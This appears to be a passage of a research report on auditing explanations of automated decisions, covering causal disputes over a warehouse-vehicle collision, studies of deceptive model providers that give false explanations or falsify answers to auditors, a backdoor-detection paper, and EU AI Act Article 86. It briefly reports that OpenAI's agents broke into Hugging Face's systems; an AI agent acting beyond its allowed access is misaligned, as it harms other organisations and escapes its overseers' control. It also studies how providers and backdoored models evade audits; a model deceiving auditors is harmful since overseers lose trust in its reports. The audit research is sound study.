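A company that investigates its own accident may prefer one causal graph to another, and the log may not show which is right. Suppose a self-driving warehouse vehicle hits a worker while in fast mode. For each of 1,000 trips, the log records whether the vehicle used fast mode and whether its supervisor confirmed that the lane was clear. Both happened on 600 trips and neither on the other 400.

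The company claims that the vehicle speeds up because the supervisor confirms. The supervisor claims that the vehicle speeds up by itself and the screen then asks for a confirmation. Their graphs differ in one equation:

- company: fast mode := confirmation
- supervisor: confirmation := fast mode

In both graphs, a collision occurs if the vehicle is in fast mode and a worker is in the lane.

| | Company's graph | Supervisor's graph |
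|---|---|---|
| Actual episode | collision | collision |
| do(confirmation = no) | no collision | collision |
| do(fast mode = no) | no collision | no collision |

The supervisor's confirmation is an actual cause of the collision in the company's graph but not in the supervisor's. Both graphs fit all 1,000 trips, much as two graphs fitted the moves of the leader and imitator in the gridworld.

Adding gates and costs does not settle the dispute. The supervisor could have withheld the confirmation at no cost, so in the company's graph withholding it is a valid witness that the supervisor could have prevented the collision. An auditor who checked the witness only against that graph would approve a claim that may be false. A better test is to clear the lane, have the supervisor withhold the confirmation, and see whether the vehicle speeds up. More precise timestamps or the vehicle's code might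 also give the answer, but the company controls access to the vehicle, the timestamps and the code.

### Auditing explanations from outside

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove in *The Bouncer Problem* that a single explanation can never expose a dishonest online service. They compare such a service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason. The service makes a discriminatory decision, finds a rule that ignores the forbidden features but gives the same result for that person, and explains that rule instead. Such rules are easy to find, because half of all possible yes-or-no rules that ignore those features agree with any given decision.

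Comparing several decisions can reveal the lie. In one example, the club tells a 62-year-old that it refuses entry to people in disguise, but it admits a 49-year-old in the same disguise. Campaigners test real clubs for discrimination in the same way, by comparing decisions about people who differ only in age.

To estimate how many such pairs a user would need, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on a German dataset of bank customers. They swapped four sensitive features between customers: employment, age, foreign status, and a feature that combines sex and personal status. Swapping all four changed 4.25% of the decisions, while swapping only the sex-and-status feature changed 0.27%. They report that a user would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding a changed decision if the service discriminates, but these numbers correspond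 to 99.9% confidence. For 99%, 107 and 1,704 pairs are enough, since 0.9575¹⁰⁷ and 0.9973¹⁷⁰⁴ are both just under 0.01. Even 107 is a lot for one customer, and a service can block users who send too many queries.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study explanations that give a simple rule for cases similar to the one being explained. A bank might explain that it refuses applicants with an income below €20,000 and two missed payments. Their auditor sees the decisions and explanations for a random sample of cases, and checks whether each rule matches the decisions in the cases it is supposed to cover.

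But the sample may contain hardly any other cases in that region. If the bank's rule covers one applicant in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 will contain about one such applicant. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of cases each rule covers. That share can be tiny when there are many features. In an artificial example with 20 features, their theorem implies that some explanations of a common type must either be wrong for at least a sixth of their region or cover less than one case in a billion.

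Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users who pool their decisions and explanations can't guarantee that a model is trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. This result depends on the auditor receiving random cases. An auditor who may submit invented loan applications can place them all inside the region an explanation covers, which makes a simple rule about income and missed payments much easier to test. This is harder with images, because realistic examples inside the region may be difficult to produce. They also stress that a rule can match the decisions and still mislead people in other ways.

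Explanations can make an audit easier if they are honest. *XAudit* (2022) finds that they can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, and that the reduction depends on the type of explanation. It leaves incorrect explanations to future work.

A dishonest provider can also falsify the decisions it shows to an auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that changing a few answers may be enough to hide an unfair model. The auditor can look for changes by comparing some of the answers with those the provider gives to the public. If the provider has changed 10 of 1,000 answers, rechecking 50 at random finds at least one changed answer about 40% of the time, and rechecking 200 does so about 89% of the time. The paper proposes an audit procedure that prevents the provider from tailoring its changes to the auditor's questions.

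Cryptography can help when a company wants to keep its model secret. *ExpProof* (2025) describes a way to prove that an explanation was correctly calculated from a particular model, without revealing the model. This would stop a bank from explaining a substitute model. But the proof covers only the calculation, so it will still be valid if the explanation method picks out features that did not affect the decision.

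*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) finds a similar limit for language models that classify text and give reasons. It distinguishes three questions about a reason: whether it has a basis in the text, whether it supports the decision, and whether it caused the decision. Its black-box test gave a strong signal on the first question and a partial one on the second, and the paper calls the third an open problem.

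More access helps with some of these problems more than others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied the information available to each. Access to a model's internal layers was decisive for detecting when a developer had reported the model's response to a different input, while extra queries and computing power mattered more for measuring unfairness between two groups. The audited models were small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to large agents.

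Goyal and colleagues also describe how little access outsiders had after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not test whether it would have acted differently if something in the episode had been different.

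### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. The right covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right also applies when a human makes the final decision, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out.

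The refused borrower would likely benefit, because Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The operator in the alarm case probably would not, because they want to know about an accident rather than a decision an organisation made about them.

Mahale's starting date for this right, 2 August 2026, appears to be correct but is open to dispute. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III, not only the record-keeping duty. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes the delay as limited to the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the delay does not appear to cover it. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the first section of Chapter III, so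 an organisation might argue that the right has no effect until those rules apply in December 2027.

Article 86 does not explicitly require a causal explanation. An organisation does not have to state what would have changed the decision, test its stated reasons by changing them, or let the person check the answer. A bank could list income and missed payments as the main elements because they weigh heavily in its score, even if changing them would not have led it to approve this loan. A court could interpret the system's "role" causally, by asking whether the bank would have decided differently without the system's output, but the article does not require that interpretation.

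A bank that bought its system from another company may itself be unable to inspect the model. The borrower has a right to an explanation of one decision, but Le Merrer and Trédan proved that a single explanation is not enough to expose a false reason.
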